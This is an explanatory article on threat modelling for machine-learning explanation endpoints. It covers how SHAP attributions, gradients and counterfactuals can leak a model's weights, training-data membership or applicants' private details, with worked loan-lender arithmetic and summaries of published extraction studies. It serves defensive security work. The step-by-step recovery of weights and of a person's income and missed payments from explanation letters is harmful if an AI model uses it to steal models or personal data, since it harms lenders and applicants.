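# Threat modelling for model explanation endpoints: access, logging and query limits

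## What is an explanation endpoint?

An explanation endpoint is an interface that returns an explanation of a machine-learning model's output, alone or together with the output itself. In software, an endpoint is an address that accepts requests from other programs and sends back responses. A lender's website might send an applicant's details to an explanation endpoint and receive a decision and a list of how much each detail counted for or against the applicant. A hospital's system might receive a diagnosis and a copy of the scan with the most important areas highlighted. With a language model, the explanation may be a written summary of the reasoning.

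A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to past examples, called the training data. It takes in features, such as income or the number of missed payments, and outputs a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A separate component, the explainer, computes an explanation of the prediction, often by running the model many times on altered copies of the input. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* documents a commercial service in which a single outside request makes the explainer call the model, compute the explanation and return it with the prediction.

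### Who wants explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that the most common users of explanations were the engineers who had trained the model and wanted to debug it. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. Loan officers and content moderators compared the model's reasons with their own judgement. At financial firms, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model and used explanations to test whether it was sound. One company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

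Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitle people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Even so, most of the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues heard about served people inside the organisation. Explanations often contradicted what experts believed, some took too long to compute in real time, and some raised concerns that recipients could use them to infer private data.

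By 2024, explanation methods were routine in at least one regulated industry. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) answered by 118 firms, found that 81% of those already using AI used some explainability method. The figures do not separate explanations for staff from explanations for customers, the distinction a security team would most want.

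More explanation does not always help the customer. In the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and paid them for correctly judging whether each decision was right. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. People who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their judgement, but on average they judged worse. People judged best overall when they saw a plain overview of the data available to the algorithm, though this overview made them worse at noticing when the data was wrong. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show how any of the four compares with a refusal that comes without one.

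### What each kind of explanation returns

Most deployed explanations are local, meaning they concern one prediction. According to Bhatt and colleagues, a local explanation can identify the feature that mattered most, the training record that mattered most, or the smallest change to the input that would alter the output.

The most direct measure of a feature's importance is the input gradient. For a model *f* and an input with features x₁ to xₙ, it is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each giving the rate at which the output would change if that feature moved slightly. On an image, the features are pixels, and plotting the size of the derivatives produces a saliency map, which highlights the areas relevant to a given class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the technique for image classifiers. Raw gradients tend to be noisy, and *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model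 Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of averaging them. Integrated gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the real one. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the input with random noise added. All of these methods need a model with usable derivatives. The output of a decision-tree model changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and lenders who use such models need other methods.

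LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which are numbers measuring how much each input feature contributed to the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear regression that gives the most weight to copies close to the original. The regression's coefficients are the attributions. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) contrasts this with SHAP, which takes its weights from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly.

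Suppose a model scores applicants on two features, income and missed payments, and its average score is 0.60 over the background data, the reference records with which an explainer compares an input. Filling in an applicant's real income, while leaving missed payments averaged out, gives 0.56. Filling in only her missed payments gives 0.46, and filling in both gives 0.36. Income therefore lowers the score by 0.04 if the explainer adds it first and by 0.10 if it adds it second. Its Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, −0.07. The same calculation gives −0.17 for missed payments. The two attributions add up to −0.24, the difference between her score and the average. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets, so explainers usually sample them or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

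Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. Local accuracy requires the attributions plus a base value to equal the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. The proof assumes a fixed rule for scoring an input with some features missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule matters. In practice, the values that replace missing features often come from background data, which may consist of real customers' records.

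A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different decision. Lenders like the format because it gives a declined applicant something to do. However, it is hard to find a counterfactual that is plausible in the real world. Bhatt and colleagues found that many techniques made crude approximations or returned the nearest training record with the opposite outcome, in which case the explanation is another person's data.

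Influence scores estimate how much each training record, rather than each feature, contributed to a prediction or to the model's error on it. In *SoK*, a systematic review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note that computing these scores usually requires access to the model and its training process, so they are mostly kept in-house.

A global surrogate is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the original across all inputs. It explains the original model as a whole, and an organisation can publish it once as a file. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global explanation, though some had researched them.

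### One loan application, two responses

Imagine a lender whose model reads 20 features and approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. An applicant for a £12,000 loan scores 0.41. The lender could send either of these responses.

| | Decision only | Decision with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Declined | Declined |
| Score | None | 0.41 |
| Attributions | None | 20 numbers, including −0.12 for missed payments and +0.03 for years at the current address |
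| Counterfactual | None | A 20-feature record that the model would approve: the same applicant with a card balance of £1,900 instead of £4,600, asking for £8,000 |
| Values returned | 1 | 42 |

The count of 42 somewhat overstates the difference. Eighteen of the counterfactual's 20 values repeat what the applicant submitted, which leaves 24 that are new to her. The score is also redundant after the first query, because SHAP attributions add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the lender's average score. If the average is 0.62, her attributions must sum to −0.21, and she can recover the average by subtracting that sum from her score. The average is the same for every applicant, so on any later query she can calculate the score from the attributions alone. Once she knows the threshold, she can also work out the decision from the score. That still leaves 22 new values per query,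 compared with a single yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information.

The number of values is only a rough guide to what a response reveals, because precision matters too. An attribution given to eight decimal places reveals far more than one rounded to "high" or "low". The number of values can also grow quickly with the number of classes. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* describes a response format that allows a separate attribution for each class, so a model with three possible outcomes could return 60 attributions for the same application.

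### The security vocabulary

A threat model describes what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can know and do. A trust boundary is a line in the system where data passes between parties who do not fully trust one another. In the loan example, it runs between the lender's servers and the applicant's browser, and all 42 values cross it.

Security researchers commonly sort attackers by what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the responses. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

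These labels fit explanation endpoints badly. NIST describes query access as submitting inputs and receiving predictions, meaning labels or confidence scores, and does not include explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" may describe a service that returns only a label, one that adds a counterfactual, or one that returns the full input gradient. These services reveal very different amounts about the model. In a linear model, for example, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the list of weights, and a single response from a gradient service contains them all.

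Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R), where f_D is the model trained on dataset D, x is the input, and R is anything else the explainer uses, such as background data. Any of these can, in principle, leave traces in the explanation, so an attacker might be after any of them.

Model extraction targets f_D: the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy of it or recover its parameters. One measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original. The owner loses a trade secret, and NIST notes that the attacker can then use the copy to prepare stronger attacks.

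Membership inference targets D by working out whether a given record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if nothing else leaks. For example, if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, finding a person's record in it reveals that they have the disease.

Inversion means reconstructing a private record, or a hidden attribute of it, from a model's outputs. NIST uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that recover a representative example of a class in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues also count attacks that recover x, the record being explained. That record may belong to a customer who applied yesterday and whose data was not used for training, so protecting the training data would not protect her.

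### The same structure, used twice

An explanation is useful because it reveals structure that the decision alone does not, and an adversary can use the same structure. The review by Oksuz and colleagues starts from this point, which is also the main reason to give an explanation endpoint its own threat model. In the loan example, the counterfactual shows the declined applicant a way to get approved. It also gives someone copying the model a point on the approval side of the decision boundary, which might otherwise take many queries to find. The attributions let the applicant notice that the lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment. They also depend on her real income and debts, so a stranger who obtained them could try to infer those figures.

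The idea is plausible, but for a particular service it could be wrong or unimportant. The explanations people find most helpful often leave out the numbers an attack needs, for example by giving two or three reasons instead of 20 decimals. An attacker may also be able to derive an explanation from the model's predictions alone, in which case switching the endpoint off would do little to help the owner. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not fully understood how much explanations reveal specifics about people's data.

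The right way to measure an explanation's marginal leakage is to run the same attack with and without the explanation, holding everything else fixed, and compare the results. Many published studies don't meet this standard because they introduce a better attack algorithm along with the explanation, so some of the improvement may come from the algorithm. Across their 25 studies, Oksuz and colleagues found no family of explanations that was uniformly unsafe. The risk depended on which signal the attacker received and how, what the attacker wanted, and what the attacker already knew.

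## How is an explanation endpoint placed in a threat model?

To build a threat model for an explanation endpoint, the owner first lists the assets that need protection. A lender would list the model's weights, the training records, the background data and the personal details of every applicant whose decision it explains. It would also list the accuracy of the explanations, because someone could tamper with them, and the lender's computing capacity, because one request can make an explainer call the model thousands of times.

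The owner then diagrams how data moves through the system, from the caller's request to every place where a copy of the explanation ends up, and marks the trust boundaries. At each boundary, the owner works out who could be on the other side and how that person could obtain an explanation. The owner chooses controls last, because a control that blocks one way of obtaining explanations often has no effect on another.

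*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, recommends much the same order of work to red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission. This advice, added in July 2026, also includes putting external services and human decision points on the diagram. An explanation endpoint may well have both, for example when a supplier's software computes the explanation and a loan officer reads it before overruling the model.

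### Describing an attack in six parts

"An outsider" is too vague a description of an adversary to base a control on. Oksuz and colleagues describe the setting of each attack with six entries, which they write as T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩:

- G is the attacker's goal and the asset it threatens, such as copying the weights or recovering an applicant's income.
- K_M is what the attacker knows about the model: its parameters, architecture, gradients or training data.
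- O is the prediction output, which may be a bare decision or a score.
- A_E is the explanation and the acquisition path, the route by which the attacker obtains it.
- K_D is any other data the attacker holds, such as records from a similar population or a practice model trained on them.
- Q is the query budget, together with whether the attacker can choose each query in the light of earlier answers.

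"Black-box" describes only K_M. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 features, s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, with secret weights. An attacker knows that the model is linear, chooses inputs freely and receives unrounded numbers. The number of requests the attacker would need to recover the weights depends heavily on what the service returns.

| The service returns | Requests needed to recover the 20 weights |
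|---|---|
| The input gradient | 1 |
| SHAP attributions | 2 |
| The score | 21 |
| The decision only | About 200 at the very least |

For a linear model with 20 features, the gradient is the list of weights, so an attacker who receives it needs only one request. A SHAP attribution for this model is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average over the background data. The attacker does not know μᵢ, but he can cancel it by sending two inputs that differ in every feature and subtracting one set of attributions from the other. If the endpoint returns only scores, he sends one input and 20 variants that each change one feature. If it returns only decisions, he gets at most one bit per request. Recovering 20 weights to three significant figures takes about ten bits each, so he needs roughly 200 requests or more, and he still learns the weights only relative to one another.

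All four services would count as black-box. Calling the gradient service white-box would also be wrong, because that implies the attacker has seen the parameters. The problem extends beyond linear models. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues on neural networks with hidden parameters, where an attacker given gradients could copy the model with far fewer queries than one given labels needed.

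Oksuz and colleagues built the six-part scheme for attacks on confidentiality and excluded those that only falsify an explanation. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of more than 70 publications up to March 2024, covers both kinds. It describes attacks that change the explanation while the prediction stays the same, which a team that monitors only the model's accuracy would miss. Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's architecture and weights and of the explanation method, so developers and malicious insiders are better placed to carry them out than customers. For a supplier or a compromised pipeline, G should therefore include false explanations as well as stolen information.

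### Five acquisition paths

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found five ways in which attackers obtained explanations. Most of the studies assume that the target returns the explanation directly in response to the attacker's own request. This is the only one of the five methods that switching off the endpoint reliably prevents.

An attacker who can still get predictions may be able to derive an explanation without the endpoint, for example by running LIME locally and requesting a prediction for each altered copy of the input. The attacker can also train a substitute model and explain that instead. Zhao and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, used explanations from a substitute to improve their reconstruction of private images even though the target model offered no explanations. Switching off the explanation endpoint forces this kind of attacker to make many prediction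 requests instead of one explanation request, but preventing the attack also requires controls on the prediction endpoint.

An attacker can also get explanations second-hand, when someone shares, leaks, intercepts or steals a report that the service gave to the right person. Switching off the endpoint does not protect reports already issued, and a lender that must give reasons will keep producing new ones. Some of these attacks depend on the endpoint at an earlier stage. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the attacker sends his own inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then applies that knowledge to another customer's report. Switching off the endpoint would stop him only if he had not finished learning.

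Privileged access covers explanations that staff compute while training or debugging a model, such as the influence of each training record on its own prediction. The remaining path is a published artifact, such as a global surrogate. Neither path involves the public endpoint, so both remain when it is switched off, and the owner cannot recall a surrogate that people have already downloaded. The evidence is thin, as the review contains only one attack study for each path. In the surrogate study, Naretto and colleagues found that surrogates could reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model did.

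### Whose explanation is it?

Oksuz and colleagues want threat models to name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately, and the second-hand path shows why. A mortgage broker might request explanations for hundreds of clients. The broker's software is the caller and each client is a data subject. The adversary could be the broker, if he wants to copy the lender's model, or a thief who has broken into the broker's files and wants the clients' incomes.

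These possibilities call for different defences. A per-caller query budget limits what the broker can collect, though honest brokers also need many explanations. It has no effect on the thief, who makes no requests. A login check would pass the broker every time, and would also pass the thief if he had stolen the broker's password. If the lender assumed that all callers were applicants asking about themselves, it would probably set a limit too low for brokers to work with, then exempt them from it. This would leave its most capable adversary with no limit.

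### Measuring marginal leakage

Once an attack is on the list, the owner needs to know how much of it is due to the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q),

where M is a measure of success for attack A, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the query budget. If M measures error, so that a lower value is better for the attacker, the sign flips.

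For the linear lender, the marginal leakage depends heavily on o and Q. Let M be the number of weights the attacker recovers. With scores alone, Q requests yield Q − 1 weights, up to a maximum of 20. With attributions as well, two requests yield all 20. The marginal leakage is therefore 19 weights at a budget of two requests, 11 at a budget of ten, and zero at 21 or more. Withholding attributions would barely protect the weights if the lender already gives scores freely, but it would protect them a lot if the lender returns only decisions, because 21 decisions are far too few to recover the weights.

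Few published attacks isolate the effect of explanations this cleanly, since researchers often change the attack as well. Liu and colleagues combined explanations with a new procedure for membership inference that queries the model many times. Their procedure still improved substantially on older attacks when run without explanations, so the explanations cannot account for the whole gain. Yan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect. They used one design to compare copying a model from predictions alone with copying it from predictions and explanations. Adding explanations raised accuracy by about 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the image dataset.

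The unit of Q is also ambiguous. Oksuz and colleagues point out that one request for a SHAP or LIME explanation may trigger many evaluations inside the service, while one gradient response may contain thousands of numbers. Attackers in two studies that both report "100 queries" may therefore have received very different amounts of information.

Even a perfectly matched experiment measures only one attack. A result of zero means that this attacker made no use of the explanation, but a better attacker might. A high Δ is therefore good evidence of a problem, while a low Δ is weaker evidence of safety.

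### What the general frameworks cover

A security team would usually start from an existing framework. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model may have. An outside caller could have query access. The supplier of an explainer could control source code, which includes third-party libraries, and an attacker who has compromised the pipeline could control the training data or the model.

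Explanations are harder to place. The definition of query access in NIST's taxonomy does not cover them, and its definitions of model extraction, membership inference and data reconstruction do not mention them. In the glossary entry for *query access*, the attacker obtains "predictions or generations". A language model's written reasoning summary could count as a generation, but a list of SHAP values is neither a prediction nor a generation.

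MITRE's catalogue has one entry for access through an inference API, the interface programs use to request a model's outputs, and another for stealing information through that interface. The second covers membership inference, inversion and extraction. The entry on inversion mentions confidence scores, and the one on extraction describes an attacker who collects the model's answers and uses them as labels to train a copy. The catalogue grades techniques by maturity, marking extraction as "realized" but membership inference and inversion only as "feasible". These grades apply to the techniques in general, not to versions that use explanations.

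The closest match to an explanation is an entry called "Discover AI Model Outputs". It covers outputs, such as class scores, that appear in logs or API responses although the system does not need them and they were not meant for the end user. The entry would cover attributions that a developer left in a response by accident, but not an explanation that the law requires the lender to give, because the applicant is its intended reader. The usual remedy for an unneeded output is to remove it, but the lender cannot remove a required explanation.

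OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of the software-security foundation's guide to AI security, lists controls such as monitoring use, limiting request rates and restricting access to the model. It also lists obscuring confidence scores, because "many attacks rely on rich output information". That reason applies at least as strongly to 20 attributions, although the control's name mentions only confidence.

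These frameworks are still worth using because they list the main attacks and most of the controls. The resource-limit entry that MITRE added in July 2026 suits explainers well, because it covers the case where one request starts several model calls. But a team that uses the frameworks as checklists could review every score its service returns without considering the attributions returned alongside them. The team has to add the explanation as a separate output with its own acquisition path.

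### A worked example: the lender

Suppose the lender with the linear model has a prediction endpoint, which returns only a decision, and an explanation endpoint, which returns the 20 attributions. Applicants and brokers can call both. A supplier provides the explainer, which holds 500 past applications as background data. After each decision, a program writes a letter containing the attributions, sends it to the applicant and keeps a copy in a store. Both endpoints write every request and response to a log. An automated pipeline refits the model each month, and an outside auditor visits once a year.

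When an application arrives, it crosses the boundary between the public and the lender's servers. The explainer combines it with the background data, calls the model and produces 20 attributions. These go back to the caller, into the log and into the letter, so three groups of people can read them, though only one group used the explanation endpoint. A second boundary separates the lender from the supplier, which sends updates in and may receive diagnostic reports. The pipeline crosses a third when it puts a new model into service, and the auditor crosses a fourth to read the log and the store.

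A dishonest broker might want the model's weights. One of his clients has three missed payments and an attribution of −0.12 for them. Another has none and an attribution of +0.06. The attribution falls by 0.18 over three missed payments, so the weight is −0.06 per missed payment. Dividing the first client's attribution by that weight gives 2, so she has two more missed payments than the average in the background data. That average is therefore 1. The broker repeats the calculation for the other features, using additional clients where these two have the same value.

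In the six-part scheme, the broker's goal is to recover the weights, he knows only that the model is linear, and the prediction output is a decision. The lender releases the explanations to him directly, his other data are his clients' applications, and his query budget can be as small as two requests. He cannot invent a missed-payment count if the lender takes it from a credit bureau, but with many clients he does not need to. He also obtains the averages of the background data, which reveal little about any one person because they cover 500 people. If the explainer instead compared applicants with a single reference record, he would obtain that person's application.

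Now suppose that someone steals a letter from the store and obtains the broker's results. The letter omits the applicant's figures but gives an attribution of −0.18 for missed payments. The thief divides this by −0.06, adds the average of 1 and finds that she has missed four payments. The same arithmetic gives her income and debts. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values from a linear regression allow this reconstruction without error. The thief's goal is to obtain a person's data. His access is second-hand, and he needs no queries because he uses the broker's results as auxiliary data.

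Rounding the attributions may not help. If the letter gives them to two decimal places, each is off by at most 0.005, which here amounts to less than a tenth of a missed payment. A letter that gave four reasons in words would give the thief almost nothing to calculate with.

| Adversary | Acquisition path | Asset at risk | Candidate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider calling the endpoints | Released by the target, or derived from predictions | Weights, training-data membership, computing capacity | Coarser explanations; query budgets that cover both endpoints |
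| Outsider with a stolen letter | Disclosed second-hand | The applicant's details | Reasons in words; restricted access to the store; early deletion |
| Supplier of the explainer | Privileged access | Background data, weights, applications, accuracy of explanations | No outgoing network connection; independent recalculation of a sample of explanations |
| Compromised pipeline | Privileged access | Training records, accuracy of the model and its explanations | Few people able to change it; checks on explanations before each monthly release |
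| Auditor, or a thief with the auditor's account | Privileged access, or letters and logs second-hand; a published artifact if the audit report includes a surrogate | Letters, log, weights | Time-limited account; samples in place of the whole store; privacy review before publication |

The table pairs each control with an asset as well as a path, because a control can work as designed and still not protect the asset at risk. For example, training the model with differential privacy would limit what it revealed about past borrowers. It would not protect the applicant whose letter was stolen, because the thief recovered her details from the letter and not from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that differential privacy also offers no guarantee against model extraction, so it would not protect the weights either.

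These controls also differ in how far researchers have tested them. Oksuz and colleagues class access and retention rules for explanation reports as proposals, and they describe the evidence that query budgets protect against extraction as partial or indirect. Restricting who can read the stored explanation letters is still justified, because it is ordinary security practice and plainly makes the letters harder to steal, even if nobody has tested this on explanation letters specifically.

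The lender should probably protect the letters first. The broker is the more likely attacker, but an applicant cannot replace her financial history the way the lender can refit its model. The monthly refit only partly protects the letters, because anyone who copied the weights in March can still decode every letter from that month.

Drawing the system also shows that the lender can store less data. For a linear model, the attributions depend on the background data only through the 20 averages, so the lender can keep those on the server and remove the 500 applications. Neither the supplier nor a thief could then find the applications there. The explainer can also use the formula instead of calling the model thousands of times, which makes an attack on computing capacity much less effective. If the lender later moves to a decision-tree model, the averages will generally no longer be enough.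 The explainer may need individual records again, in which case the lender will have to put them back on the diagram.

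## What can an outside caller learn about the model?

A caller who wants to copy a model usually sends it inputs, records the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. An explanation helps if it contains something the caller would otherwise need more requests to discover. In published experiments, the reduction in requests ranges from a thousandfold to none, depending on the model and the kind of explanation.

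An attacker's purpose determines what counts as a good copy of the model. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) separates theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service or to sell a rival one, so he needs accuracy, meaning that the copy gets the right answers. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to rehearse other attacks on the copy, so he needs fidelity, meaning that the copy agrees with the original even where the original is wrong. A copy can be as accurate as the original and still have much lower fidelity, because two models that each get 85% of yes-or-no decisions right may disagree on as many as 30% of them. The best result for either attacker is a functionally equivalent copy, which agrees with the original on every possible input.

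### Linear models

The lender with 20 features reveals all its weights through one gradient or 21 exact scores. The same applies to any linear score s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, which has d + 1 unknowns. Each score gives one equation, so an attacker who receives only scores needs d + 1 requests. To find a feature's weight, the attacker raises that feature alone by an amount t and divides the change in the score by t. If a response contains both the gradient and the score, the attacker can also work out b from it.

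Many lenders convert the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which makes the model a logistic regression. The gradient of p is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p), so the attacker only has to divide. If p is 0.41 and the gradient for missed payments is −0.06, the weight is −0.06 ÷ (0.41 × 0.59), or about −0.25. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, copied a one-layer model of this type that classified MNIST images, which are handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. They needed one response containing a gradient and a prediction, compared with 784 predictions alone. (Their model had no constant term b, which saves a request.)

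### Gradients of neural networks

A neural network's gradient changes from one input to another, so a single response is not enough to recover the network. Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can still exactly recover a simple network with one hidden layer of h units. The network computes f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), where Aᵢ is the list of weights leading into unit i. A unit contributes nothing until Aᵢ·x rises above zero. The points where units switch on divide the input space into cells, and within each cell the network is linear and its gradient is constant.

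The attacker picks a random line through the input space and compares the gradients at two points on it. If they differ, at least one unit switches between the points. He keeps halving the interval until only one switch remains inside it. The difference between the gradients on either side is then wᵢAᵢ, up to its sign. After doing this for all h units, he works out the signs from 2h scores.

With h hidden units, the number of requests grows as h log h and does not depend on the number of features. A network with 784 features and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. A response with a gradient and a score contains 785 numbers, so any method would need at least about 100 responses, or about 78,500 if each response contained only a score. The proof assumes that the lists Aᵢ are linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

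For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's predictions and gradients. The copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, the same design took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold.

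Counting queries exaggerates the advantage an attacker gets from gradients over predictions. Ten gradients with respect to an MNIST image contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions with a score for each of ten digits contain 10,000. With gradients, the attacker makes a hundredth as many requests but may receive about as much data.

In these experiments, the attacker had 10,000 suitable images and used the same network design as the target. Milli and colleagues also tried the attack without these advantages. When the attacker sent random noise instead of digits, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries without gradients. Gradients sometimes helped very little when the two network designs differed, for example when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

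*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022) later made the attack practical for an attacker who starts with no images. The attacker trains two networks together. A generator produces images on which the copy and the target give different outputs, and the copy learns to match the target on those images. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the target's output would change if an image changed slightly. Earlier attacks of this type estimated this from many extra predictions, whereas MEGEX takes it from the gradient explanation. According to Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and the attack without explanations needed 20 million to match it. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%.

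Services often smooth gradients before showing them, which can make the gradients less useful to an attacker. Miura and colleagues ran MEGEX on CIFAR-10 against a target model with 95.54% accuracy. With raw gradients, the attacker's copy of the model soon became highly accurate. With SmoothGrad, the copy ended at about 60% accuracy when the explainer averaged 25 noisy versions of the image, and at about 40% when it averaged 10 or fewer. More averaging therefore helped the attacker, probably because it cancelled the random noise. Integrated gradients also gave about 40%. In theory, two integrated-gradient explanations of slightly different inputs reveal the raw gradient, but the researchers had found this hard on deep networks.

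Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. Their attacker had real images and used the gradients only to train the copy, while MEGEX also needs them to generate images. An owner therefore can't assume that processed gradients are safe just because one attack failed on them. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Miura and colleagues found that random images worked about as well as generated ones, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

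Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, compared model extraction with and without six kinds of explanation. Their attacker knew the network's design and had some of its training inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed about 1,600 queries with gradients, instead of 10,000 without explanations, to make a copy 25 percentage points less accurate than the target. Few attackers would want such an inaccurate copy. The MNIST result is more worrying for a model's owner because, with LIME, the attacker matched the target's accuracy after about 1,000 queries, roughly 90% fewer than without explanations.

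On two other datasets, most explanations did not help. Gradients and LIME made the copy worse on Covid images, and hardly any explanation made a difference on sensor recordings of human activity. Quan and colleagues think the gradients were too small to be useful. The mean squared value of the raw gradient was 0.74 for CIFAR-10 and less than a billionth for the activity data. They attribute this to overfitting, which had raised the confidence of the models' predictions so much that small changes to an input barely affected the output. This account is plausible, but it rests on only four datasets.

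Quan and colleagues also estimate that a commercial query costs about $0.25. At that price, the 2.5 million queries in the MEGEX experiment would cost $625,000. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch costs far less, so an attacker would pay that much only for a model they could not easily build themselves.

An attacker who only wants to fool a model may not need a copy of it. Quan and colleagues tried to disguise photographs so that an image classifier would mislabel them. With 1,000 queries, they succeeded 1.7% of the time when the service returned only its top label, and 61% of the time when it also returned gradients as explanations.

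### Counterfactuals

An attacker who receives only decisions learns little from most of them, because most applicants are far from the decision boundary and even a rough copy of the model would classify them correctly. He can locate the boundary between a declined applicant and an approved one by testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the gap. Ten requests narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. A closest counterfactual gives him a point at the boundary in one response.

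For a linear classifier, one exact counterfactual can reveal the whole decision rule. Suppose there are two features, measured in comparable units, and a lender declines an applicant at (2, 1) and returns (3.5, 3) as the closest approved point. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights must be in the same proportion as the changes, 1.5 to 2, or 3 to 4. The counterfactual is on the boundary, and 3 × 3.5 + 4 × 3 = 22.5, so the lender approves anyone for whom 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 22.5. The attacker can reproduce every decision without knowing whether the real weights are 3 and 4 or 30 and 40.

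This works only if "closest" means straight-line distance. Many services prefer counterfactuals that change as few features as possible, because these are easier to act on. Such a counterfactual still gives a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. With 20 features, the attacker would generally need 20 such points to determine the boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that Otto and colleagues proved linear classifiers can be recovered exactly from a small number of targeted queries, again assuming the service returns exact counterfactuals.

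Aïvodji and colleagues, who published the first study of extraction from counterfactuals, did not make that assumption. They used DiCE, a common tool that searches for counterfactuals approximately, and trained the copy on both the inputs they sent and the counterfactuals they received. One of their targets was a small neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was trained on Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census.

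| What the attacker knows about the training data | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has other records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed, but not how features relate to one another | 86% | 93–94% |
| Does not know the distribution | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the network's design gave the attacker no significant advantage, and neither did an explainer that used the training data. Fidelity rose when the service returned several counterfactuals per query. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch, because none depends on an earlier answer.

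As a baseline, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals, and it reached only 81% fidelity. This baseline was probably broken, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much counterfactuals help. Its accuracy was 76.06%, about what a model would get by predicting low income for everyone, since about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. Their credit-card baseline seems to have had the same problem. Its accuracy was 77.86%, and about 78% of customers did not default.

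If the baseline really was predicting one class for everyone, a constant guess achieves 81% fidelity. An attacker who did not know the distribution beat it by less than five points, even with 1,000 queries. The counterfactuals may have helped partly by supplying equal numbers of both classes, which Aïvodji and colleagues list as an advantage of the method. But an attacker with only decisions could get some of the same benefit by giving the rarer class more weight in training. The 93% figure is still good evidence that the attack works, but much weaker evidence of how much the counterfactuals contributed.

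In 2022, Wang and colleagues improved the attack with a method called DualCF. The attacker requests a counterfactual, then requests a counterfactual of that counterfactual. The two results are close together on opposite sides of the boundary. Without the second point, the copy's boundary tends to fall somewhere between the first counterfactual and the original applicant, who may be far away. Oksuz and colleagues report that the two-sided version extracts models more efficiently, though each pair of points takes a second request.

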